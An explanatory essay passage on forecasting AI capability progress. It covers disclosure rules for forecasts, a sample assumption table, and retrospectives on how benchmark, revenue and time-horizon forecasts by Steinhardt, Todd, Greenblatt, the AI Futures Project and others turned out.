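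A year in a title can even belong to a proposal rather than a forecast. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same group published in 2026, proposes about a decade of slower, more transparent development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. A reader who knew only the two titles might think the group had moved its forecast 13 years later.

### What the EU and AI companies require

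Public forecasters can choose how much to disclose. AI companies have some obligations, mostly ones they have accepted voluntarily. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

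The code comes close to requiring a list of included gains but doesn't prescribe one. A company could state that it assumes recent trends will continue, without explaining whether those trends include better scaffolds or help from AI researchers. The public may not see the estimate, because companies give their full safety framework to the EU's AI Office and need to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

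Companies' own policies have been less demanding. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for informal forecasts of whether further training and elicitation would improve a model's results before the next full round of tests. Such forecasts cover a gain that many public forecasts omit, but only over a period of months. OpenAI said in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, that it would forecast how risks were developing so that it had time to prepare safety measures. Neither policy specified a format that would let outsiders compare forecasts' assumptions.

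### A short assumption statement

A forecaster could put the main assumptions in a small table beside the headline forecast. For each gain, readers need to know how the forecast treats it, what evidence supports that treatment, and how the date would change without the gain. The November update did part of this by noting, next to some of its dates, that the method did not model further speed-ups from automation.

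Suppose a forecaster starts with the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 and assumes it doubles every 129 days. The 50% horizon then reaches one working month in June 2027. The forecaster adds three months by judgement and publishes this headline: "September 2027, unless a law or agreement stops the largest training runs for more than three months. The trend alone gives June 2027." The statement below the headline could look like this.

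| Gain or adjustment | Treatment | Evidence | Effect if removed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Continues at its recent rate | Company spending supports this until about 2027 | 16 months later if compute growth halves from the start |
| Faster growth in time horizons since 2023 | Included in full | Doubling time of 129 days since 2023, 188 days since 2019 | 7 months later at the long-run rate |
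| Superexponential growth | Left out | Mostly theoretical arguments | 2 months earlier if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last |
| Further speed-up from AI research | Separate scenario | Few measurements, mostly from inside companies | 5 months earlier if horizons grow 1.5 times as fast |
| Obstacles nobody has listed | 3 months added by judgement | Past revisions of similar forecasts | 3 months earlier |

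The first row relies on Whitfill and colleagues' model. Each effect assumes that the other rows stay the same. Someone who rejects superexponential growth can still accept the forecast for this target, but expecting a chip shortage would be a reason to plan for a much later date.

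## How past choices turned out

A forecaster who lists the gains behind a forecast can later find out which of them caused a miss. The forecaster may have left out a gain that arrived, or misjudged the size of one that was included. A forecaster can also predict a benchmark score correctly when readers wanted to know something else, such as how much useful work AI can do. Few past forecasts listed the gains behind them, so sorting their misses takes some judgement.

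### Gains that forecasters left out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and the result was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

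The MATH record came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva also used majority voting, which added almost 17 percentage points according to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Without voting, the score would still have been about 33%, so the forecasters missed more than one gain.

The size of the miss also depended on luck. Minerva's result appeared on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic.

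Steinhardt forecast the next year's MATH score himself. He listed possible gains, estimated what each might add, and guessed that some of them would arrive and together add about 14 points. By June 2023 the record had risen to 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) estimated where the increase had come from.

| Gain | Forecast, in points | Later estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
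| Something better than majority voting | 8, up to 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4, but unlikely | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training data in general | not listed | 2 |

Several individual estimates were wrong, but the total was close. The result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respect. An improvement on voting did appear and added about 10 points, but its developers had trained it on data that was not allowed under the question.

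Two questions are a small test, but the results support allowing for "some gain from this list". Superforecasters in a tournament the same year did worse. They first gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024, and the record passed that level a year early. Steinhardt attributes the error to their failure to predict Minerva, whose result came out close to the deadline for those first forecasts.

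Pimpale and colleagues' low forecasts for the end of 2025 belong in the same category, since they excluded inference scaling and most elicitation.

### Gains that forecasters made too small

Other forecasters included a gain that did occur but underestimated its size. According to a retrospective quoted in a forum discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report was close on spending and chip prices but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

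The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it.

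Todd compared typical forecasts with the latest results and checked whether his own forecasts had stayed within the ranges he gave. He didn't calculate a single accuracy score for each group. The table shows four of the questions.

| Forecast | Other forecasters | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
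| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The outcomes fell within Todd's ranges for three of his five formal forecasts. His other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

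Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders predict will take six months takes six to 18. This is a loose rule, since the wait can be up to three times as long as predicted. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, that AI could arrive any time from late 2026 to about 2031.

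#### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames his early misses partly on his choice of trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. At METR's doubling times of 89 and 196 days, the time horizon would double 8.2 or 3.7 times in two years. If the fast trend continued, a forecaster who chose the midpoint would have predicted a horizon almost five times too short. But the midpoint was a reasonable choice if both trends seemed equally likely, so the miss alone doesn't show bad reasoning.

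His other explanation is about the scale of the scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 18%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in a year, the same progress in each of the next four years would raise it to about 8%, 15%, 26% and then 42%. A forecaster who added two points a year would expect 12% after those four years.

This may have affected the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced its benchmark, the best model solved none of the hard problems. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted a score of 14% on those problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

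The institute warns that the benchmark's problems change, so later models may score lower on newer sets, although the question can no longer resolve below 33%. The set also had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the best of four such models would do so about 18% of the time, so luck could explain part of the miss. Todd's 53% must come from a different result or set of problems, but it also suggests the forecast was too low.

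An outdated starting point can make a forecast too low, just as underestimating growth can. In the 2025 survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI, but Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the figure they saw by the growth they expected, the old data explains about half of the miss on a logarithmic scale, and faster growth than they expected, at 4.8-fold in a year, explains the rest.

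#### Scoring before the deadline

Todd's comparison probably makes forecasters look more conservative than they were, because in October he scored several forecasts for December. A record score can only rise, so by October it may already have passed a forecast that was too low, but it is too early to tell whether any forecast was too high. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high.

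*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a similar problem. Its author reviewed predictions for 2026 five months early, after noticing by March that the one for the 50% time horizon was too low. Reviews prompted by an obvious underestimate tend to find more underestimates.

### Gains that came late or small

Some expected gains were slow to appear. At the start of 2025, AI companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and Ryan Greenblatt thought this might raise the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. In his August review for Redwood Research, he found that companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but there had been no very large jump in capability.

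Progress was still somewhat faster in 2025 than in 2024. Time horizons doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 days the year before. Greenblatt thought a single jump with OpenAI's o3 might account for the difference. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

Reinforcement learning arrived, but those who expected a sudden jump overestimated its immediate effect. A reader of the Redwood Research review suggested that the recent fast trend already included the easy gains from this training. If so, anyone who added a further jump to that trend counted those gains twice.

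Some people predicted much faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. It also lists Aidan McLau's 60% prediction that in the same year one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, but none did.

#### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

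AI 2027 made enough dated predictions for its authors to compare the pace of real progress with their scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaged over categories such as compute and revenue, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

Individual predictions differed widely from that average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace relative to a central path from the forecasting model, but at 0.66 times relative to the mistaken curve in the published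 graph.

The grade for AI's effect on research was low for a different reason. After the scenario was published, a METR trial found that early-2025 AI tools had made open-source developers slower, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began. Its estimate for late 2025 was now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The project had therefore misjudged the starting level, which is weaker evidence about how fast AI assistance was improving.

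The method of averaging also matters. Using the individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute, and the authors didn't want compute to dominate the result. They convert a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. In the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 51 months, until mid-2029, and at 84% it would take 39 months, until mid-2028.

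In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and used about 75% for their forecast. The higher grade doesn't show that progress sped up, because they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which progress had been slow. Their largest remaining error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get.

Stretching the calendar also assumes that everything in the story moves at one pace. If revenue is ahead of the predictions while research speed-ups are behind, an average pace can't show when AI will automate research, because that date depends much more on some of the predictions than on others.

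### Forecasts that measured the wrong thing

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that a forecast can be accurate about a benchmark and still mislead people about real work. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI had published how often its AI succeeded at research tasks of different lengths, and Google had published a similar chart covering a single period.

Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used these to calculate 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI used. Estimates based on capability index scores and METR's benchmark were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high.

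Some of this gap was expected. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this, and also that AI 2027 had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. If the specialist is a full ten times faster, the remaining gaps are about 3-fold and 4-fold.

A constant gap between benchmark results and real capability delays a forecast but doesn't change its growth rate. At one doubling every 129 days, a 33-fold gap adds a delay of about 650 days, and a 3.3-fold gap about 220. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or AI 2027 implied. If that continues, extending the benchmark trend will overstate real capability more each year.

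Four months of data can't establish this. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam credits METR for working on more realistic benchmarks, but he thinks forecasters should now rely on company data. He is less persuaded by METR's finding that AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress, because Anthropic redacted the best evidence. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though they did not determine how much came from AI.

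Revenue is the best evidence that AI isn't much less useful than forecasters expected. It has beaten most forecasts, including AI 2027's, in which the largest company had a revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. Customers evidently pay for AI that needs supervision, so a 16-minute horizon at 80% reliability doesn't mean AI has little value. But high revenue doesn't show that AI can do long research projects alone, which many forecasts of a feedback loop require.

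In mathematics, some forecasters trusted benchmarks too little. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved problem by December 2027, partly because he thought that solving hard problems with known answers might not carry over to original work. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Full validation could take years, but AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October. McLau's failed prediction for 2025 was much closer to the announcement date than the researchers' median was.

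The difference may be that a mathematician or a computer can check a proof much as they would a benchmark answer, while research at a company involves unclear goals and decisions that nobody can check quickly. If so, forecasters need a different allowance for each kind of work, and very few have enough data to estimate one.

Forecasters have also overestimated some things. Steinhardt's forecasters expected image recognition to become more resistant to deliberate tricks than it did. In an older forecasting tournament analysed for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, participants underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in compute and publications. The median forecast in the 2025 survey was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

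### Few cases and shared errors

Many of these dozens of results depend on the same events, so they amount to fewer independent tests. Most of the recent underestimates concern the fast trend since 2024. If ten independent forecasts each have an even chance of being too low, the chance that all ten are too low is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on whether that trend continues, the chance is close to 50%.

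The forecasters overlap too. Todd belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the AI Futures Project helped analyse the 2025 survey that its members also use to judge their own scenario. People who publish reviews of their forecasts may be unusually careful, or unusually keen to defend a particular view.

Nearly all the resolved forecasts cover periods of two years or less, when compute was growing quickly. Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead would therefore provide little evidence about whether a base case should include compute growth after 2028 or a feedback loop that makes research accelerate indefinitely.

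With so few cases, forecasters can easily overcorrect for the most recent error, as Greenblatt may have done in his 2025 review. After the expected jump failed to appear, he predicted that time horizons would double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. This implies a time horizon of just under five hours in February 2026, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's new tasks explain part of the difference, since they had raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising Greenblatt's figure by the same percentage still gives only about seven hours, although METR's 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

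Whole groups of forecasters can also revise their views together. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025 and sharply earlier in November 2026. Within nine months, experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These revisions may be justified, but they make the next set of forecasts depend even more on the same recent events.

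In 2022, Steinhardt forecast the MATH record by estimating the remaining gains, and came much closer to the actual 69.6% than if he had assumed the previous year's rise would repeat. The record had just risen by 43 points in a year, and another rise of that size would have taken it to 94%.
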